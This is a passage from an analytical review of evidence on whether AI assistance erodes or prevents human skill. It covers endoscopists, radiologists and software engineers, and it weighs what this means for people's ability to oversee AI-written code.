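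However, adjustment only corrects for recorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remained. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have had fewer adenomas than those the centers saw in the autumn.

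The number of diagnostic examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. But some of the extra examinations replaced screening examinations that the study did not count, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of diagnostic examinations did. The change in patients seems the more serious problem.

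Budzyń and colleagues also had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the scope. Doctors who hurry this step miss more. Data on withdrawal time would show whether the doctors spent less time looking or saw less in the same time, but not whether AI was to blame. They could have hurried because their schedules were crowded or because they were used to software helping them look.

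The study's other measures gave mixed results, which is another objection to its finding. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the main measure. The drop missed statistical significance (p = 0.071) because adenoma counts vary so much between patients. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination, and doctors found cancer in six examinations before and eight after. Siddique points out that cancers and large growths are easier to see. Any loss therefore probably affected smaller growths, though advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

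The journal's December 2025 letters focused more on what a fall in detection would mean than on whether it had happened. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who can count on the software redirect their attention, for example from scanning every frame to exposing the whole bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish data show no gain elsewhere that would make up for the missed adenomas. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors wait for the software's box to appear instead of searching. A lesser concern of theirs is serrated polyps, which look different from ordinary adenomas and which the study mostly left out of its detection rate.

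In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the effect might be larger for those polyps. They described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Detection was also lower with the AI on

During the same winter, the doctors found growths in 186 of 734 examinations with AI, or 25.3%. This is also below the 28.4% they had achieved on their own in the autumn, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The result is still surprising, because AI had raised detection in trials. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. The same proportional gain would have raised the Polish centers' rate from 28.4% to about 35%.

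One explanation is that the doctors got worse at finding adenomas and the software made up for only part of the loss. In that case, installing it lowered detection even on days when it was running. Budzyń and colleagues add that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the doctors in their comparison groups may already have been used to working with it.

The other explanation is that something else about that winter, such as different patients or more hurried examinations, lowered detection on all days. The software would then have added its usual benefit to a lower starting point. Raising 22.4% by a fifth gives about 27%, and chance could explain the difference between that and the observed 25.3%.

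Both explanations therefore predict roughly the same pair of numbers. To separate them, Budzyń and colleagues would have needed a center that went through the same winter without AI. If AI caused the fall in unaided detection, the 25.3% makes the finding more alarming, but it is also a reason to doubt that AI caused the fall.

### Lost skill or lost attention

Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani questioned whether someone with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

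A rough calculation supports Osmani. In the skill equation from Catalini and colleagues, someone whose skill fades at 20% a year would lose about 5% in three months if they stopped practicing completely. The Polish doctors kept practicing, and the study includes 648 of their unaided examinations from the second period, compared with 795 from the first. Such a small reduction in practice seems unlikely to have cut detection by a fifth.

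A change in attention could take effect much faster. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when detection software was running, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. If the Polish doctors had begun to search less actively, they may have kept their skill but used less of it, like the programmers who fixed far more errors once they had seen their first results. The distinction makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma was missed, but a hospital would not need to retrain doctors who only had to look harder.

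### Evidence from Norway and Japan

A newer trial directly tested whether an effect remains after endoscopists stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Seven were relatively inexperienced and had previously performed 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies. The table shows how often each group found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

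| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. Of the six experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. When the Polish doctors' unaided detection fell, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. A temporary effect would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill.

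Other differences between the studies make the Norwegian result less reassuring. AI did not help the experienced Norwegian endoscopists find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. Some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. The Norwegian trial also counted only polyps of at least 5 millimeters, so it would miss a loss that affected mainly the smallest growths, as the Polish loss may have. Nor could the trial rule out a moderate decline, since the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

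A Japanese study casts doubt on the idea that alternating between AI-assisted and unaided work worsens doctors' unaided performance. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a hospital that had installed the detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms. Over three years, the doctors' detection rate without AI did not decline. According to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the analysis covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software was installed kept improving in their unaided examinations, while the others stayed about the same.

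This is better evidence about long exposure than three months in Poland. But doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, and those gains could hide some harm from AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that it came from a single hospital and that the team included developers of the software.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that in the same data doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in two groups of equal size. They suggested that the software distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimeters across. Software designed to catch small, subtle growths would hardly affect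 whether a doctor notices something that large, so they thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way that the matching had missed. That seems plausible, but it also shows how easily such differences can produce a striking result in this kind of study, including the Polish one.

Together, these three studies give little support to the idea that experienced endoscopists permanently lose skill after months or a few years of using AI, though a temporary drop in vigilance remains possible. All three measure how doctors perform without AI. A doctor who oversees the software needs above all to find the growths it misses, and none of the studies reports how often doctors did that.

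### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

No published study appears to have measured how well radiologists read scans without AI before and after a long period of using it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four medical databases up to August 2026 for studies of AI and clinical reasoning, including unaided performance after exposure to AI. The review's only study of lasting skill is the Polish one. Sánchez did not aim for completeness, and the review leaves out the Norwegian and Japanese studies, so it may also have missed a radiology study.

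The gap is surprising because radiology would be easier to study than colonoscopy. A hospital could give radiologists a set of old scans with known diagnoses, and a similar set a year later. Using similar sets would avoid important differences between patients, which were the main weakness of the Polish study.

Radiology instead has good evidence about how people read scans while AI is helping them. The largest trial, MASAI, assigned more than 105,000 Swedish women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI. This is a strong argument for using AI in screening, but the trial did not test what the radiologists could do alone, and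 reading 44% less also gives them much less practice.

Smaller experiments show what happens when the AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the mammograms.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
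|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than not when the suggestion was wrong. This is automation bias rather than evidence of lost skill, since the radiologists used the suggestions for only one experiment and could presumably have rated many of those mammograms correctly without first seeing a wrong answer. The experiment predates current AI systems, but that matters less than usual because the researchers chose the errors themselves.

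The effect of AI also varies between people in ways that are hard to predict. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) describes an experiment in which 140 radiologists looked for 15 kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays. Some did considerably worse with AI than without it. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not predict who would benefit. The experiment tested an earlier generation of AI, and fewer radiologists might do worse with a more accurate system.

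The effects of older software were already uneven. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* describes Povyakalo and colleagues' reanalysis of data from 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms with and without computer prompts. With the prompts, the 44 weaker readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the six best readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. The software marked mostly easy cancers, so the absence of a mark may have wrongly reassured strong readers.

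### Newer reader studies

Recent studies mostly find that AI helps less experienced readers. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a Singapore study from November 2025, found that AI raised the share of cancers caught from 56.9% to 61.6% for junior residents, from 55.4% to 64.1% for senior residents, and from 68.5% to 70.5% for consultants. The gains were statistically significant for both groups of residents but not for consultants. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, published in March 2026, found that the three junior clinicians in a group of five improved the most.

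These results are only weak evidence against the finding that experience does not predict who gains, because they compare the averages of small groups. In Singapore, the consultants' confidence interval ran from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 6.4, which includes the 4.7 points that junior residents gained. Consultants also had less room to improve. A department would be unwise to assume that any particular senior radiologist can safely ignore the question.

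Radiologists can also make too little use of AI. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested three radiologists in 2025 on X-rays of children, some of whom had intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another. The AI alone caught 81.7% of cases, but using it did not improve the radiologists' catch rate, which was 49.7% without it and 47.6% with it.

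The radiologists wrongly flagged 22.9% of healthy children without AI and only 7% with it. Applying signal detection formulas to the pooled figures shows that their sensitivity (d′), or ability to tell sick children from healthy ones, roughly doubled with AI, from 0.73 to 1.42, while their alarm threshold (c) rose from 0.38 to 0.77. Because they became more reluctant to raise an alarm, the improvement reduced false alarms but did not help them catch more cases. That may be the wrong choice for a condition that needs prompt treatment. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three readers, and one of them was responsible for much of the change.

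All these studies compare reading with and without AI over a short period. They show that a wrong suggestion can mislead a skilled reader and that a good one can help an unskilled reader, but they can't show what either reader could do after five years.

### Trainees who learn with AI

Experienced doctors learned to find adenomas and tumors before AI software was available. Trainees may learn with it from the start, which could help them develop the skill or make them dependent on the software.

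While the AI is on, it helps trainees and less-experienced endoscopists find adenomas, according to the pooled randomized trials in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026). In an earlier trial, *Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality* (Yamaguchi, Shimoda and colleagues, 2023), six trainees worked in pairs with experts, and each patient had two examinations in a row. Trainees missed 25.6% of adenomas with AI and 38.6% without it, although the share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma did not differ significantly.

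Such gains are good for patients, but they could hide a trainee's weaknesses. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* reports on a study of about 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which detection rose where the software was available. It also reports that an editorial on the study warned that trainees might use the software as a crutch and that nobody would notice until it was taken away. A quarter of the 124 endoscopists surveyed for the study worried about overreliance, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

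In the Norwegian trial, which did withdraw the AI, less experienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had it. Their detection rate afterwards was 36.3%, compared with 31.9% at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor had performed each examination. On this evidence, AI helped them while they used it but had no lasting effect on their skill, good or bad.

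The last phase took place on average 17 months after the first. If the doctors would otherwise have improved in that time, AI may have held back their learning. But Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies, so many of these doctors may already have leveled off. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which makes the result imprecise. Since all seven had learned the basics without AI, the trial provides little evidence about never-skilling.

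*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study, comes closer. It compared the later independent work of endoscopists trained with AI and endoscopists trained conventionally, and the AI-trained group did better. This is the right comparison for never-skilling, and the result points against it, but the study involved only six doctors, so one unusually careful person could have produced the difference.

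There is even less evidence on radiology trainees. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight residents scored the severity of lung damage on 150 chest X-rays from COVID-19 patients without AI, with AI on request, and with AI built into the display. This design can show how the form of assistance affects a resident's scores, but not how residents develop over years of training with AI compared with years without it.

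AI can also teach trainees the wrong thing. Tsim and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues (2026) in which medical students saw misleading explanations from an AI. Their diagnoses were less accurate than those of students who saw no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched how often they were right. Students may not know enough to recognize a bad explanation, as an experienced doctor might, and could carry the error into later cases. The experiment only tested diagnosis with the explanations at hand, so it does not show that the errors lasted.

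Much of this learning happens without supervision. In a survey that Tsim and colleagues cite, 85.5% of medical trainees used AI for clinical decisions, writing or research, but 97.1% had received no formal instruction in it.

Beger, Korchi and Agten describe a problem that would develop more slowly. If AI handles routine scans, trainees will read fewer of them and may not develop the judgment that comes from reading many. Routine scans are mostly normal, and a radiologist who has seen thousands of normal lungs has a better sense of what an abnormal one looks like. Trainees would then see mainly difficult cases, with less experience of normal scans to help them recognize what is wrong. No one knows whether this is happening, because finding out would take years of following trainees who read different numbers of routine scans, then testing them with the AI switched off.

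## Software development: what people learn and retain when AI writes the code

Software engineers now hand over far more of their work to AI than endoscopists or radiologists do. In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the figure in its stock-market listing filing, which LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) also covered.

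The amount of code per engineer had grown to about 45 times its 2024 level. TecStudio calls this productivity, but more code does not necessarily mean more useful software. At this volume, people can closely read only a small part of the code. If an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and contributes 4,500 today, checking one day's code at 300 lines an hour would take 15 hours.

Engineers elsewhere reported spending less time writing code well before that, with weaker tools. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, in October 2024 and April 2025. In the second survey, 82% of 101 respondents said they spent less time writing code when they used AI, and 2% said they spent more.

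The shift from creation to verification that Vella and Blincoe describe was modest. They asked engineers how much time each task took with AI, on a scale where 3 means "about the same" as without it. Among people who answered both times, the average for reviewing, testing and debugging together rose from 2.77 to 2.92. Both averages are below 3, so engineers felt they spent slightly less time on verification than they would without AI, though they saved less time there than on writing code. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 82% were checking more. Some of the freed time probably went into directing the AI and correcting its output, which Vella and Blincoe call "supervisory engineering work" and which the six listed tasks did not capture well.

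A newer survey suggests that checking AI-generated code has become routine. In June 2026, Jahan, Alam and colleagues surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*. About 90% said they regularly verified AI-generated code, mostly by reading it. But 73% agreed that AI-assisted development may harm collaboration, learning or the growth of developers' skills. Checking regularly does not ensure that developers check well, as the Python experiment with seeded errors showed.

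### The paradox of supervision

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They reported using Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work and that the rest needed their supervision.

Some worried that they were losing the ability to supervise. One interviewee explained that Claude goes straight to the problem, whereas people who debug a hard problem by hand read a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, and understand the whole system better as a result. For example, an engineer looking for the refund bug by hand might read the discount code and learn how it rounds amounts. That wouldn't help fix the refund bug, but it could help the engineer spot a mistake when an agent changes the rounding next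 month.

Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which supervising Claude takes coding skills that may fade when people rely on Claude. One employee was more concerned about being able to use AI safely than about being able to write code alone. A senior engineer mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, an ability they credited to having learned software engineering "the hard way". They thought a junior engineer would need deliberate effort to develop it.

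This paradox arises only if ρ, the learning rate of supervising, is below 1.

Several engineers did not share the worry. One said AI still made them think problems through, and that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning in some areas. Another said they had lost only less important skills, such as making charts. A third admitted to getting worse but thought the skills could come back if needed. A fourth objected that people who talk about "getting rusty" assume coding will someday go back to how it was before AI.

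The last objection counters the fear of being unable to code for a living, but not the paradox, because engineers need to diagnose faults in AI-written code now, even if nobody ever writes code by hand again. Relearning only helps people who notice they need it. The first two engineers may be right about themselves, but their impressions are poor evidence. Vella and Blincoe mention a randomized trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI and believed it had made them 20% faster. That trial used early-2025 tools, so its speed result is out of date, but it shows how badly people can misjudge their own work. The same caution applies to engineers who feel their skills slipping.

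The study's participants were also unusual. They worked for the company that makes the tool, their answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. The best models they had were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which needed much more help than today's. Even then, supervision was becoming lighter. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took in a session without human input roughly doubled on average, from 9.8 to 21.2, while the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. That leaves people with less practice at stepping in, as Bainbridge warned about rare alarms.

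### The Trio experiment

Shen and Tamkin tested what programmers learn rather than asking them to report it. They recruited 52 people who used Python at least once a week and had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a database.

The participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the complete solution on request.

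Afterward, everyone took a quiz without AI. It had 14 questions on debugging, reading code and concepts, worth 27 points. The AI group averaged about 50% and the other group about 65%, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). AI users spent about 23 minutes on the tasks and the others about 25, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The best reading of the published quiz results is a gap of about 15 percentage points, though the figures do not quite agree. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, but they report it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15.4%. Anthropic's blog post about the experiment gives the averages as 50% and 67%, while its chart shows about 50% and 65%. Only 65% fits a gap of 4.15 points. The 17% is not the relative difference either, since a drop from 65% to 50% is almost a quarter. Neither source explains the number, and others have since repeated it, including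 *Agents That Teach* (2026). The discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty from testing only 52 people. The reported gap and effect size imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 27 percentage points.

The largest gap was in debugging, which matters most for diagnosing an agent's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors (a median of three during the tasks, compared with one for AI users) and had to fix them. Some errors were typos, but others involved the ideas behind Trio. For example, if a programmer calls an asynchronous function without the keyword "await", the function does not run and Python prints a warning. Someone who has to work out why the timer prints nothing learns what the keyword does, while someone given correct code by the assistant may never see the warning. This explanation is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin did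 not test it directly, and they had not planned in advance to compare question types.

Nobody in the experiment knew Trio beforehand, so it shows a failure to learn rather than a loss of skill. Experience did not seem to prevent this, since programmers with seven or more years of experience also averaged lower scores if they had used AI than if they hadn't. The experiment was too small to measure the gap precisely at each experience level, but the result supports the earlier point that a senior engineer can be never-skilled in a new tool.

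The study has other limitations. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it cannot show what people would remember a month later. Participants earned a flat fee, had no further use for Trio and were told to work as fast as they could. One AI user wrote afterward that they had wanted to understand the library better but knew there wasn't time. The groups also differed slightly at the start. Before the experiment, six people in the group without AI got full marks on a short test of asynchronous programming, compared with three in the AI group. Adjusting for speed on a warm-up task barely changed the result, but that task used ordinary Python and did not test knowledge of asynchronous programming.

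### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
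| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, slightly above the 65% of the group without AI. But this compares the better-scoring half of the AI users with everyone in the other group, including those who would have scored badly with or without AI, so it doesn't show that people who ask good questions learn as much with AI as without it.

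Participants also chose their own pattern of AI use. Someone who already understood asynchronous programming could ask better questions and would have done better on the quiz anyway. In the bottom row, confusion may have led to the pattern rather than resulted from it, because people who are lost have more errors to ask about. The 86% comes from only two people.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Participants solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that was taken away for the last three. The 37 people who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89% of those last problems, compared with 77% for the group that never had it. Both groups had practiced without AI, so AI could not have caused the difference. The people who ignored the assistant were probably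 more able or more motivated, though an easy pretest had not shown it.

To find out whether the patterns themselves matter, researchers would have to assign them at random, for example by having half the AI users ask only conceptual questions.

### Goedecke's objections

The software engineer Goedecke accepts in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people who hand a task to AI learn less from it, but he objects for several reasons to drawing larger conclusions from the experiment.

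One criticism is that half of the AI users spent time retyping the assistant's code by hand. He calculates that the rest were about 25% faster than people without AI. This is a fair objection to any claim that AI doesn't save time, but it doesn't affect the quiz result, because people who retyped the code scored about the same as people who pasted it. If anything, this suggests that typing code teaches very little, and that people learn from working out what to type.

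Goedecke also points out that engineers are paid to deliver working software, not to learn. He compares them with doctors, who are expected to keep learning outside their daily work, and suggests that engineers might someday need to spend 20% of their time studying their own code. This changes who is responsible for the learning, but it implies that engineers using AI will learn less from the job itself.

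His best argument is that doing more tasks can make up for learning less from each. The experiment allows a rough check, if quiz scores are taken as a measure of learning. The AI group learned 77% as much as the others, so they would have needed to work 1.3 times as fast to keep up. Their average times imply that they worked about 1.1 times as fast. The four people who had AI write everything learned 60% as much and would have needed to work 1.7 times as fast, but they worked about 1.3 times as fast.

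In this experiment, speed did not make up for the lost learning. The calculation probably overstates how much AI users learned relative to the others, since some of everyone's points came from guesses or earlier knowledge. If people would have scored 20% without doing the tasks, the AI group learned only two-thirds as much as the others. Today's agents can easily work 1.7 times as fast as a person. But people may learn less from each task when an agent does all of it, and they probably learn less from the tenth change to the same billing service than from the first.

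Goedecke also wonders why the researchers used GPT-4o when better models existed. A newer assistant would probably have saved more time, and it might have explained Trio better. It would also have left people with even fewer errors to learn from. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people using them have less to do, but their experiment did not test this.

### Reviewing an agent's code

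A later experiment did use an agent. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files, summarized its changes and let them accept or reject each one. The other half used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

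Students who used the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then did much worse on 12 questions about their own code, scoring more than 0.8 standard deviations below the other group. In both groups, students who had done well on a background quiz understood their code better. But with the agent, weaker students produced pages as good as stronger students did, so a teacher or manager looking only at the finished page could not have told them apart.

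Some of the questions matter more for oversight than others. Some asked students to recall which functions their code contained, which a reviewer could look up by opening the file. Others showed a piece of code and asked what it was for, or what would happen if somebody changed it. Agent users did worse on questions about purpose, but they showed no clear disadvantage in predicting the effect of a change, which is closest to diagnosing a fault. In the Trio experiment, the largest gap was in debugging. In both experiments, people learned less about code they did not write, but the results differ on whether diagnosis suffers most.

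Balepur and colleagues also had the students add features to their page, such as a reset button, using only the limited chatbot. The former agent users did slightly better because they started from better code. After adjusting for the quality of the first version, the former chatbot users did better. But a student who built an equally good page without an agent was probably a stronger programmer, and a 12-question background quiz may not fully correct for that difference.

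Students who reviewed the agent's work more carefully also understood it better. Seven students who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for six who let changes through automatically. The careful reviewers had also scored higher on the background quiz, so reviewing may explain only part of the difference, and they still scored below the average of the students who used the chatbot. This is some evidence that ρ is below 1 for understanding a particular piece of code, at least when reviewing means clicking "accept". An experiment lasting about two hours cannot show whether people can learn to read code well without writing it.

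The students rated their own understanding lower when they used the agent, but still preferred it for new tasks. One student rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

### Evidence from other kinds of work

Research outside software has found mixed effects when people lose access to AI. Liu and colleagues ran three experiments, two with fractions and one with reading comprehension. In each, people practiced for about ten minutes with or without an AI assistant, then all solved three problems alone.

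| Experiment | Solved alone after practice with AI | Solved alone after practice without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version (305 people) | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second version (585 people) | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension (168 people) | 76% | 89% |

The second version is a better guide than the first. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but AI users could meet this threshold by copying answers. The second version replaced the rule with a pretest taken without AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

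People who had practiced with AI also skipped more problems, although the difference was not significant in the second experiment. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping a problem suggests that someone did not want to try. Reduced effort may therefore explain part of the apparent loss of ability. It could matter just as much for oversight, since following a refund through five files takes patience. But the participants had no stake in the results, and Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effect lasts even an hour.

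Liu and colleagues build on a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practiced mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Other students had a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. They did even better in practice, and about as well on the exam as students who had never had AI. The trial supports the claim that the way people use AI affects what they learn, and it does so more strongly than the six patterns because the researchers assigned the two versions at random. But the students were beginners practicing for an exam, and an engineer who wants a finished billing change has less patience for hints.

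By contrast, customer-support agents in the call-center study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond mentioned earlier seem to have learned from the AI's suggested replies. When software failures took the AI down, agents who had used it still resolved problems faster than they had before they got it. The gains were larger for those who had used it longer.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reported in 2018 on a firm that had for years used software to automate much of its bookkeeping for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants discovered that they had forgotten how to do routine tasks. The case study has no test scores from before the software arrived, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. But unlike any of the coding experiments, it covers experienced people who had relied on automation for years.

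These results conflict less than they seem, because the researchers made different comparisons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers with their own past performance. The coding and school experiments compared AI users with people who spent the same time practicing without AI. Both results can be true of the same person. The programmers who used AI to work with Trio presumably learned something about it from the tasks, but they would have learned more without AI. The call-center workers might also have improved faster with a different kind of training.

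The tools also differed in how much people could learn from them. A support agent reads each suggestion, decides whether to send it and sees the customer's response within minutes. In effect, the agent studies hundreds of worked examples with quick feedback, and good replies are fairly easy to imitate. The accountants' software did its calculations out of sight, so they had little to learn from. People who asked for answers to fraction problems saw the solutions but had little reason to study them.

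A coding agent can resemble the support agents' AI when the engineer studies each change, or the accountants' software when the engineer approves it because the tests pass. Nobody has measured how common each practice is.

### Experienced developers over time

No published experiment appears to have measured how well experienced developers work without AI before and after months of using agents. *Agents That Teach* warns of a loss of skill that is invisible in the short term, but it relies heavily on the Trio experiment, which measured how people learned something new over about an hour. Vella and Blincoe followed professionals for six months and asked how AI had affected their skills, but their paper does not report the answers, which would be opinions rather than test results.

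The claim that coding agents deskill experienced engineers rests on engineers' self-reports and evidence from other occupations. There is better evidence that people who use AI learn less about new tools and new code. Over a career, losing old skills and failing to learn new ones could be hard to tell apart. A Go programmer may keep all their Go skills and still become a worse reviewer, because the code they review increasingly uses libraries they have never worked with by hand.

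A direct test could be simple. Researchers could have developers debug code with seeded errors without AI, randomly assign some of them to write part of their code by hand for a year, and then test everyone again with different errors. They would need about 175 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, or about 90 per group if scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.7.

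Keeping participants from using AI may be harder than recruiting them. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about 35% and 25% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, in sessions of little more than an hour. A company could avoid this problem by using the call-center study's method and comparing how quickly its engineers fix faults when the AI service is down with how quickly they fixed similar faults before they had it. The outages would have to be long enough that the engineers don't simply wait for the service to come back.

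## Whether people can judge work they cannot do themselves

Losing the ability to write code would do little harm to oversight if people could still judge code written by others. They might be able to, because checking work is often far easier than producing it. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but even someone who knows no solving techniques can check a finished one in a few minutes. They only need to make sure that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 and that the printed digits are still in place.

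Code comes close to this when it has a complete set of tests. If the tests covered everything the billing service should do, someone who couldn't read Go could accept or reject an agent's change just by running them.

### What a checker has to know

The rules of sudoku completely define a correct solution, but many other tasks have no such rules. Suppose a courier firm wants a route through 50 towns that is shorter than 2,000 kilometers. Anyone can check a proposed route by adding up the distances. If the firm wants the shortest possible route, the checker must also show that no other route is shorter, and nobody knows a fast method of doing this that always works.

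Judging a system design is more like the second task. A reviewer can confirm that each part of a billing system does what its description says. To tell whether the design is good, the reviewer also has to think of other ways to build it and of cases it leaves out, such as a bank reporting the same refund twice. A doctor checking a diagnosis has a similar problem, because the symptoms may fit the diagnosis well but fit another disease better.

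People find omissions hard to notice even in their own field. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight AI-written analyses of a TV company's sales. None of the ten had worked in programming or data science. They read plain-language accounts of the AI's methods and a warning that the AI often made mistakes. The three who did best earned a bonus.

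Participants flagged explicit errors more often than omissions. Five of the ten noticed that the AI tested only $1,000 when it had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200. But most did not notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored the season, which matters a great deal in marketing. Nobody named the variables that the AI should have added to a sales forecast.

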